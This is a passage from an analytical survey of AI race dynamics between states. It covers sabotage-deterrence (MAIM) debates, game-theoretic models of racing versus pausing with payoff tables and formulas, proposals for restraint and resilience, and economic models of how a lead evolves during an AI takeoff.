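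Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe how a mistake might happen. One state begins to hide its AI work, and a rival wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the world's most advanced system. To keep its threat of sabotage credible, the rival considers firing missiles at the data centre, which its owner might see as the start of a larger attack.

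Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. In their view, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments into attacking even if nobody had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. They reject the charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that this describes the pursuit of total dominance and that resisting such a pursuit is self-defence. They also expect norms to change, noting that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930.

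An AI race brings a risk of war with or without MAIM. The doctrine could reduce that risk by making rivals' signals clearer, but it could also add to it, since armed forces would prepare attack plans in advance and leaders would feel pressure to prove that they had not been bluffing. MAIM would make war less likely overall only if the clearer signals prevented more wars than the standing threat caused. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they cannot determine whether a deterrence regime or an open race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation.

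### Dispersed and hardened projects

A government that expects sabotage could improve its security, spread its computing over many sites or move it underground. AI might help by finding and repairing weaknesses in software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a worried rival would have to choose between doing nothing and firing missiles. Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck might be able to block the strike, which would give it a reason to hurry.

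Hendrycks and Khoja expect hardening to be slow, expensive and visible, so rivals would have time to object or catch up. But visible hardening creates a security dilemma, because data centres need protection from criminals and terrorists as well as foreign governments. *Superintelligence Strategy* itself recommends keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists. A company that improves its security for that reason may look to Beijing as if it is preparing for a recursion.

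Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that MAIM will weaken over time even if nobody hardens anything against sabotage. Better chips and algorithms steadily reduce the hardware needed for a given level of AI, and both would keep improving outside the largest data centres. A state could eventually pass today's frontier without a large, conspicuous site. They think sabotage might slow progress for a while, but find it implausible that it could halt progress permanently.

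### Amendments and alternatives

Abecassis proposes a red line much earlier than automated research. States would forestall advanced AI altogether by limiting the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Chip factories and large data centres are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, and a state that acted earlier would have more time to correct a mistake. However, an earlier line would delay some benefits of advanced AI. It would also require governments to take the danger seriously while superintelligence still seems remote, when a threat to attack over chip production or data centres would be hardest to believe.

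In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, later proposed reversing the policy. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also invest in intelligence, keep up with the other's progress and make itself more resilient. The United States would disperse, conceal and harden its AI infrastructure to make an attack less likely to succeed, and it would keep the ability to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay visible and vulnerable, so Mazarr recommends something close to what they fear.

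Much of this disagreement is about how fast takeoff will be. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, so no single moment would give a state complete dominance. A state could then protect its projects without frightening its rivals too much. But if recursive AI improvement can produce a huge lead within months, the same protection hides what rivals most need to see. *Superintelligence Strategy* is more persuasive if takeoff is fast, although a very fast takeoff would leave no time for an escalation ladder. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also propose relying on resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, hoping to deter conflict without disrupting American AI progress.

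Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum neither endorse nor reject deterrence. It could give alignment research more time, but it could also push states to build AI systems that seek power over foreign rivals, and such systems might be harder to control. Deterrence and cooperation could support each other, with deterrence providing time and cooperation helping states use it well, unless the threats made cooperation impossible. They think deterrence is most worth pursuing if there is strong evidence that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is imminent.

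### The conditions that MAIM would need

MIRI's essay draws on research on military deterrence to set out seven conditions for a deterrent to succeed. Critics dispute most of them in MAIM's case, some more than others.

| Condition | What is in dispute |
|---|---|
| A state cannot reach dominance without crossing the red line | Whether a recursion is the only likely route |
| Rivals can see when it crosses the line | Whether espionage is enough before inspections begin |
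| Rivals can explain where the line is | Whether a vague line, clarified by talks and early sabotage, is good enough |
| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Whether they can stop a project or only delay it |
| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Whether they would risk war with a nuclear power |
| The threatened cost outweighs the prize | How governments value dominance, failure and falling behind |
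| The deterred state responds to costs and benefits | Whether fear, ambition or domestic politics would override them |

The last condition is the least demanding, since a government only has to consider costs and benefits, not calculate them perfectly. Willingness is harder to establish in advance. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so the United States might mistake a real threat for a bluff. Small acts of sabotage could show that China was serious, but American leaders might then refuse to back down for fear of looking weak.

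Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat of sabotage will restrain a government only if it thinks its rivals see advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or a path to dominance, because otherwise it has no reason to expect sabotage. Mazarr sees little sign of such beliefs so far. American officials assume that their country is ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

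## The view that rivals have reason to hold back, and the game theory behind it

A government might hold back from building superintelligence without being threatened if it concluded that racing would leave it worse off, even if it won. *The Manhattan Trap* reaches this conclusion from two assumptions that advocates of racing already make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but they argue that anyone who accepts both should oppose the race.

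### How a race could defeat its own purpose

An American project to build superintelligence would first have to avoid a preventive attack by China or Russia, perhaps a limited strike made in the hope that the conflict would not escalate. *The Manhattan Trap* considers three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of this, and finds a problem with each. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide the project, but a project that large would need more electricity, chips and staff than anyone could conceal. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close and leave no time for safety.

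Better security could stop China from erasing the American lead by stealing the research, but if it succeeded, China would have more reason to attack. A project concentrated in a few guarded sites is also easier to hit.

Even if the United States got through this period without a war, it would still have to control the AI it had built. Katzke and Futerman give no probability of failure, but they argue that failure would be both worse and more likely if AI did provide a decisive advantage. It would be worse because a system that can defeat every foreign army can also defeat its owner. It would be more likely because a lead is likely to become decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, which leaves the least time to develop methods of control.

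Even an obedient superintelligence would give a few people in a company or security agency a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. A coup would become much easier, and checks and balances would depend on the goodwill of whoever ran the project. The United States could therefore lose its own liberal democracy in a race meant to protect it from China. This danger should trouble voters and legislators more than the people who expect to be in control, so it may restrain a government less than the other dangers do.

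Rendall and colleagues give a slightly different list of dangers: a rival may overtake the United States, the race may cause a war, and humanity may lose control of AI. They also answer Aschenbrenner's argument that a long lead would give the United States time to work on safety. They say this depends on China not starting a war before the United States reaches superintelligence, and on the United States then being able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. It also depends on the American government wanting to use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

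Racing also weakens safety research, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. If a race doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, or to use it for safety work, before a more powerful one arrives. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a system is dangerous. Such tests are useful only if the developer can stop when a system fails them, and a developer in a close race may feel unable to.

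A complete technical solution to alignment would still leave other ways for AI to cause a catastrophe, defined as an event that kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad. Someone could misuse an obedient system, a threatened state could start a preventive war, or a series of smaller shocks could bring down institutions one after another. People could also gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors were doing so. The remedies include laws and treaties, which take time to agree on however fast the research goes.

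Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner would achieve dominance, since its rivals might be only slightly behind. An intelligence explosion might open up a large enough gap, but that is also when humans are most likely to lose control of AI. If they did, no government would have the advantage.

All this makes racing look dangerous, but holding back may also be dangerous if the rival carries on. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance of China building one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it cares only about its own survival, it will build the superintelligence. But the 20 per cent depends on what China expects America to do, and China may be reasoning in the same way, which makes this a problem for game theory.

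### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment developed at RAND in the 1950s, and RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) revisits it. In the original, two captured criminals must each decide whether to betray the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn this into a choice between racing and holding back. The numbers below are the payoffs they assign, with the state's own first and its rival's second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact size.

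| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **State races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* identifies this as the standard reply to people who want to stop AI development: everyone would like to stop, but if we do, they will build it. Trust does not help, because each state would race even if it were certain that the other would not. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for racing, would make restraint worthwhile.

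The alternative is the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, while either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who waits for the stag goes hungry if the other runs off after a hare. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that the AI race looks more like this:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **State races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

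Now the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. The game has two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither state can gain by changing its choice alone. Both states hold back in one and race in the other. Two states that want restraint can still end up racing because each fears that the other will.

In a stag hunt, each side does better by holding back if it is confident enough that its rival will too, and it does not need to be certain. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the average payoff is 5p for holding back and 3p + (1 − p) for racing, so holding back is better when p is above one-third. *The Manhattan Trap* uses payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone, which lowers the threshold to just over 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification of a pause could work even if it were far from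 perfect.

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if a state would do better by racing while its rival holds back than by holding back together, and a stag hunt if the reverse is true. Two American officials could agree about how bad a mutual race would be and still disagree about which game they are in. An official who thinks that winning alone would bring lasting security will see a prisoner's dilemma, while one who thinks that even a lone winner would face war or an uncontrollable AI will see a stag hunt.

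This creates a difficulty for Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in three steps. They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, but the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not achieve dominance. Racing alone is now worth the same as mutual restraint, and racing is still better if the rival races, so a cautious state has no reason to hold back. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. A reader who doubts that Washington and Beijing would cooperate productively can therefore accept the paper's account of the dangers without accepting its conclusion.

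They take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic and warn that racing can be a self-fulfilling prophecy because it gives the rival a reason to race too. They add that human extinction might be far worse than a rival's dominance. If that made a mutual race worse than losing to the rival, a state would do better to hold back even if the rival raced.

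### What rivals know about each other's progress

Besides racing or stopping, real competitors can cut some of their safety work and keep the rest. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in "Racing to the Precipice" (2016). Each team in their model has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety from none to complete. More safety slows a team down. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance that the world avoids disaster.

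Hostility makes the teams take more risks, because a team that hates its rival has more to fear from losing. Surprisingly, the danger grows when competitors know too much about each other's progress (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*).

Suppose that speed and safety are both measured in points, and that giving up one point of safety adds one point of speed. Two teams that know they are level have an even chance of winning. Either could ensure a win by giving up one point of safety, and the other would then have to give up two to get ahead. If a team knows only that its rival's speed lies somewhere in a 100-point range, giving up one point of safety raises its chance of winning by just one percentage point, so it has much less temptation to do so.

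The effect of arms control inspections therefore depends on what they reveal. Inspections can support restraint by showing that a rival is keeping its promise to pause, but if they show that the rival is only just ahead, both sides could cut corners on safety. A system that showed compliance without showing progress would avoid this problem, though it is unclear whether anyone could build one.

### A model of racing and pausing

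Roussel and colleagues start from the model in "Racing to the Precipice" but replace its continuous choice of safety level with a single decision to race or pause. They also allow a catastrophe to be worse than losing to the rival, whereas in the older model a team that completely hates its rival regards the two as equally bad. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

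Their two players are a frontrunner and a laggard, and each chooses once. The model has five quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap between frontrunner and laggard | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
| W | Winner's advantage, or how much worse it is to lose than to win if no catastrophe happens | 0 to 1 |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence to both sides, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | Can exceed 1 |
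| σ | Uncertainty | Above 0 |
| s | Safety, or the chance that the winner keeps control | 1 for pausing, 0.85 for racing |

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

This is 50 per cent at parity. If σ is 0.1, it rises to 73 per cent with a gap of 0.1 and to 88 per cent with a gap of 0.2.

A state that races while its rival pauses gains a speed boost of B = (1 − s)/σ. If P is now the state's own chance of winning when both choose alike, its chance when it races alone is

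P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B))

and its chance when it pauses alone is

P / (P + (1 − P)e^B)

If s is 0.85 and only one side races, the effect is the same as adding 0.15 to that side's capability. When the two sides are equally capable and σ is 0.1, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent.

Each state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

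where s is its own safety and r is its rival's. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe costs C whoever causes it.

If two equal states both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of a safe win. With W set at 1, losing safely is worth nothing, so the pause is worth 0.5 to each. If a state racing alone wins, say, 80 per cent of the time, its payoff is 0.8 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or 0.68 − 0.12C, which is better than a mutual pause only if C is below 1.5. This assumes that the paused rival would be perfectly safe if it won. If a lone racer created a 15 per cent risk whether or not it won, its payoff would be 0.68 − 0.15C, and racing would be better only if C was below 1.2.

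If C is 1.5, the drop from losing to catastrophe is one and a half times as large as the drop from winning to losing. A government that considers human extinction just as bad as living under its rival has a C of zero. One that considers extinction ten times as bad as defeat has a C of about 10.

With the exact formulas instead of the round 80 per cent, two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1 have these payoffs:

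| Outcome for one state | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races alone | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |
| It pauses alone | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |

When C is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When C is 3, it is a stag hunt, because racing alone is worse than a mutual pause but pausing alone is worse still. When C is 10, pausing is better whatever the rival does. The same model can thus produce both games in the dispute, depending on how bad governments think a loss of control would be.

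### The four worlds

The points at which a state changes its choice come from two formulas. Let Q be its rival's chance of winning when both choose alike. A state whose rival is pausing will also pause if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × Q − 1

A state whose rival is racing will still pause if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × Q − 1

Depending on which of these conditions each state meets, Roussel and colleagues distinguish four worlds. In Preemption, the only stable outcome is a race. (The name refers to getting ahead first, not to an attack.) In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. The gap matters as well as the cost, as these results for W = 1 and σ = 0.1 show:

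| Gap | Frontrunner's chance if both choose alike | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Does not occur | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | C below 1.4 | Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Subversion arises because a weak contender has little to lose. With a gap of 0.2, the laggard has only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both states pause, but 38 per cent if it races alone. When C is 2, the better odds outweigh the extra danger. The frontrunner still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and prefers to keep pausing, because joining the race would raise the total risk of catastrophe from about 6 to 15 per cent.

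A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing easier. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, two equal states can sustain a mutual pause once C passes 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, and it also lowers the start of Safe Harmony from 8.9 to 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. But one of the two states always wins in their formulas, so σ measures how much luck decides the race, and raising it makes pausing easier because racing then improves a state's chance of winning by less.

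The worse a loss of control would be (the higher C is), the less a state needs to trust its rival before pausing. At parity, with C at 2, a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 79 per cent likely to do the same. That threshold falls to 48 per cent with C at 3 and 13 per cent with C at 6. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect verification could be good enough, but only for governments that consider a loss of control several times worse than defeat.

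### What the result depends on

The 15 per cent risk is an assumption that Roussel and colleagues chose with the help of surveys. In those surveys, the median estimate of the chance of extinction is often around 5 per cent, while between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The surveys ask about advanced AI in general, not about the extra risk from racing. In the round-number example, where a lone racer wins 80 per cent of the time, racing would be worthwhile until C reached 6.5 if the risk were 5 per cent, but only until C reached 0.25 if it were 30 per cent. People who agree on every other number in the model can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether to race if they disagree about how difficult alignment is.

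No one can measure C either, and governments may judge it very differently. Rendall and colleagues quote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which draws a comparison with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". That slogan implies a C of zero or less. At the other extreme, Katzke and Futerman cite the physicist Arthur Compton. Discussing whether the first atomic test might set the atmosphere on fire, he said that accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity.

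A difference of opinion about how much to fear catastrophe could be enough to prevent a pause. Suppose two states are evenly matched, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, but C is 5 for one and 1 for the other. The state that fears catastrophe less will race whatever its rival does. The more fearful state would join a mutual pause, but it will not pause alone unless its C is at least 8.9, so it races too. The result could be the same if the more fearful state merely believed that its rival was unconcerned. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences in belief to future work.

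They do argue that governments' and the public's estimates of C are rising. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, and in polling the institute published in 2025, 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Governments founded AI safety institutes in 2023 and 2024. This is good evidence that concern has spread, but weaker evidence about how a cabinet would compare catastrophe with defeat, because people can want safer AI and still want their own country to win.

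A "pause" in the model is also only a slower, safer race, which one state still wins. The weaker state will probably lose even if both pause, which helps to explain why it might race alone. A real moratorium could keep both sides where they are, or the leader could share the benefits of winning. If the leader made losing worth half as much as winning, the laggard in the Subversion example would agree to pause once C passed 1.3 instead of 3.6. But the commitment problem would remain, because the laggard would have to believe that the leader would keep its promise after winning.

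The model also leaves out time. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game, states would pause until they had more to gain from getting ahead than from further safety work. A moratorium might then collapse just as alignment began to look solved. The race in their model also ends when someone wins, but in reality the loser might still build its own superintelligence, which would carry a separate risk of disaster.

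Other models include some of the factors this one omits. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two rival games and accounts for the returns states earn before AGI arrives, as well as their beliefs about its cost and timing. These early returns could mean that a state gives up much more by pausing, because it would also lose the profits and military uses available before AGI. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

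In *The Suicide Region*, Tan notes that standard theory advises an investor to wait when the outcome is extremely uncertain, yet the United States and China are speeding up their AI investment while acknowledging that it could end in catastrophe. Tan explains this by treating the race as a contest over who moves first. The pay-off table shows how fear of catastrophe can fail to restrain a state in such a contest. When C is 3 and the rival is already racing, joining in raises the state's chance of winning from 18 to 50 per cent, but raises the total risk only from about 12 to 15 per cent, because the rival was likely to win anyway.

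### Restraint without a pause

Mazarr wants rivals to hold back from attacking or subjugating each other while they continue to develop AI. He calls this "Resilient Equilibrium". It is meant to make both governments confident enough in their own position that neither feels a need to strike.

Mazarr's programme has four parts, beginning with restraint and reassurance. Washington and Beijing would promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists who use AI to design biological weapons. The United States would also limit how it used new AI capabilities, so that others did not expect it to use them for domination. He admits there is too little trust for such promises to solve the problem alone, but thinks they would give later measures a foundation.

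The second part is for intelligence agencies to follow foreign AI programmes, watch for misuse and loss of control, and learn to identify who was behind an attack. Mazarr expects this work to become more important than reporting on foreign armed forces. The third part is continued investment in AI and its applications, so that the United States never falls so far behind that it is tempted to do something desperate.

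Resilience, the fourth part, matters most to him. It includes protecting data centres but extends to all of society, with much stronger cybersecurity, plans for running essential services when systems fail, disaster recovery, public training, and research on alignment and control. He expects a growing number of separate AI-enabled attacks and accidents. Few of these would come from another great power, so threatening Chinese data centres would do nothing about most of them.

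In terms of the game models, resilience reduces the winner's advantage, because a country that can absorb cyberattacks and retaliate has less to lose from being second. This would make a mutual pause easier to sustain and, without one, would reduce the fear that drives a race. Frelinger and Mueller likewise aim to avoid disaster along the way and keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it.

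But Mazarr's programme may be hard to tell apart from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a racing state as one whose main aim in AI policy is to get to AGI before others. A state that only wants to avoid falling behind has a different aim, but it may buy the same chips and train the same models. If China responds by doing the same, the two countries could end up in a race that neither intended. Keeping up with each other also does little to delay systems that neither side can control. That matters less if progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion would also want an agreement to slow down.

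Governments could reduce the danger of losing control of AI without agreeing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues argue that no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. Similarly, during the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Although the least cautious developer might cause a catastrophe for everyone, a single state that solved alignment could share the solution with all the others. Joint research would be better still, though they warn that a race would make it harder to arrange.

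### The case for getting there sooner

In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could be safer, whereas everyone discussed so far in this section wants to slow the race or make it less intense. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when each state has to guess what its rival can do and intends, and a wrong guess could start a conflict. In her view, a faster and more transparent race would give states a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Kreps also describes AGI as a "cognitive infrastructure" that could help governments make better predictions and avoid misunderstandings.

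Suppose that uncertainty about AI creates a 2 per cent chance of a major war each year. If the uncertainty lasts ten years, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If faster development cut that to four years, the risk would be about 8 per cent. Speed would then be worthwhile as long as it added less than about 10 percentage points to the risk of some equally bad outcome, such as losing control of AI.

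Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that speed adds a great deal of risk. He says that AI companies are already cutting corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will worsen as their systems become more powerful. He forecasts that by 2027, AI will be able to do most economically valuable tasks that people do on a computer, and that it will also make cyberwarfare and the development of biological weapons much easier. He argues that careful regulation could not keep up with such fast progress.

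Kreps's argument also holds only if the arrival of AGI ends the uncertainty in a way that calms both sides. This is plausible if the two states reach AGI at the same time. If one gets there a year earlier, the other may no longer be uncertain, but it will know that it is losing and has little time left, which is when preventive war is most tempting.

A fast race is also unlikely to be transparent. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to make states more secretive, since each wants to protect its discoveries. If rivals did reveal their progress, "Racing to the Precipice" suggests that two states that found themselves nearly level would cut more corners. Openness could therefore reduce the risk of war by mistake, which is Kreps's main concern, but increase the risk of laboratory accidents, which concern Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. States could partly avoid this trade-off by being more open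 about their intentions and safety measures than about how close they are to AGI.

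## Whether a lead grows or shrinks during takeoff

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo think a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI does most of the research, while Hanson and Christiano expect followers to keep up. Economists and forecasters have modeled takeoff with equations, mostly to estimate how fast AI will improve, but the same equations give some indication of who will be ahead.

### The same lead at different speeds

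Suppose the leader is always six months ahead. If capability doubles every four months, those six months contain one and a half doublings, so the leader is about 2.8 times as capable as the follower. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable, as in the earlier example.

The size of a gap also depends on the scale used to measure it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess, where a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of winning. The same progress by chess programs looks steady in Elo but exponential in odds. "64 times as capable" therefore means little without specifying what has doubled six times. A laboratory that can run 64 times as many AI researchers on its chips has an advantage that is easy to picture, but a benchmark score 64 times as high may not correspond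 to anything a general or an engineer could use. A lead measured in months avoids this problem because it depends only on when each side reaches the same level.

### When progress feeds on itself

If AI can do AI research as well as people can, better software lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers improve the software further. Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how much improvement a given amount of research produces. If each doubling of research input yields more than one doubling of software quality, every doubling comes sooner than the last, even if the laboratory buys no more chips. If it yields less than one, progress slows down. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that researchers conventionally estimate this yield by comparing how fast software has improved with how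 fast research input has grown.

Economists usually write the relationship as

Ȧ = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is the efficiency of the software, Ȧ its rate of improvement, L the amount of research labour and δ the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0, because they find the easy ideas first. Over the long run, each doubling of labour yields λ/β doublings of efficiency.

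When AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the number of chips, C, multiplied by A, so the equation becomes

Ȧ = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, each doubling of research input yields 1.2 doublings of software efficiency. After ten doublings, the software's growth rate has doubled. With λ at 0.4 it yields 0.8, and after ten doublings the growth rate has halved.

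The capability gap between two identical projects six months apart would therefore widen in the first case and narrow in the second, even though the follower stayed six months behind in both. Unequal chip supplies change the lead in time as well. If λ is 0.6 and the follower has a fifth of the leader's chips, it improves from any given level at about 38 per cent of the speed the leader did. It needs 2.6 months to make the progress the leader made in one, so without copying it falls further behind even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause an explosion.

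The ratio is uncertain, and the best estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, while research input triples. Each doubling of input therefore yields one doubling of efficiency. But they also cite an estimate of tenfold improvement a year, which would raise the yield to 2.1 doublings, and one of 2.5-fold improvement, which would lower it to 0.8. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) attribute the disagreement among experts to a lack of strong evidence, because earlier studies relied on flawed data and models.

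### What more researchers cannot speed up

A laboratory could have a million AI researchers and still have to wait for its experiments to finish. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if progress depends on experiments whose computing needs do not fall as software improves. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to the final training of its models, and nearly all the rest went to experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

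If experiments are the bottleneck, a lead in chips matters more and a lead in AI researchers matters less. This would help an American company that is three months behind another but owns as many chips. It would hurt China, because its laboratories could copy an American model but would still run far fewer experiments with it.

How much a rival gains from stealing algorithms may also depend on its chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence from Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress has mostly benefited very large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals the smaller of A and T, multiplied by T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Suppose the leader has 100 units of each, for a capability of 10,000. A rival that steals all the leader's algorithms but has only 20 units of computing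 power reaches 20 × 20, or 400. If capability were simply A × T, the rival would reach 2,000. In the extreme case, better algorithms also don't help the leader until it has the chips to use them, so an explosion in software alone would stall.

It could also stall because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the process. If training a model involves two steps that each take half of the computing power, making one step a thousand times more efficient cuts the total by only about half. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, most likely where results are easy to check. A rival watching from outside would see the leader shoot ahead and might conclude that it had only weeks left to act, even though the leader was about to get stuck and the rival would soon have a spurt of its own.

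### Models of one leading project

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), among the most detailed models of takeoff, follows one leading project through three stages. In the first, AI comes to do all the project's coding. In the second, it catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI does all the research and may improve itself to superintelligence. By then, better coding hardly speeds up progress because the project is short of computing power for experiments. The fastest takeoffs need a "taste-only singularity", in which each doubling of capability comes faster than the last solely because the AI's research taste keeps improving. This depends on whether taste improves faster than good ideas run out.

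In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasting model's creators, gave a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence would follow fully automated coding within a year and a 60 per cent chance that it would follow within three. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added the leading AI model's training run to its simulations. A software improvement now has no effect until the developer has trained a model that uses it, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, also expects delays that the equations leave out, so in a quarter of his simulations AI takes at least six months to go from automated coding to outperforming top human experts.

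The AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters, many of them intuitive guesses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses eight. It criticises the larger model as extremely sensitive to the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to forecast automated coding, one based on companies' revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up their engineers, and all three give similar dates. METR's model mostly produces between 300 and 3,000 times as much research output by 2035, without the superhuman research taste behind the faster forecasts. A follower could fall far behind in this scenario too, but it would have years to react.

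*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research across several sectors of an economy, with less emphasis on a single laboratory. One feedback loop runs between sectors, as when better software helps to design better chips. Another runs through the whole economy, as higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, growth reaches a singularity, a date at which the equations give infinite output, within six years. The loop through the economy is slower and favours whoever has factories and customers as well as good models. That could help a country that trails in software but leads in manufacturing.

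Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop also works for a single company, which can spend its revenue on more chips. According to the AI Futures Project's figures, the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. But investors fund much of the leading laboratories' spending, and a government could fund a laggard's.

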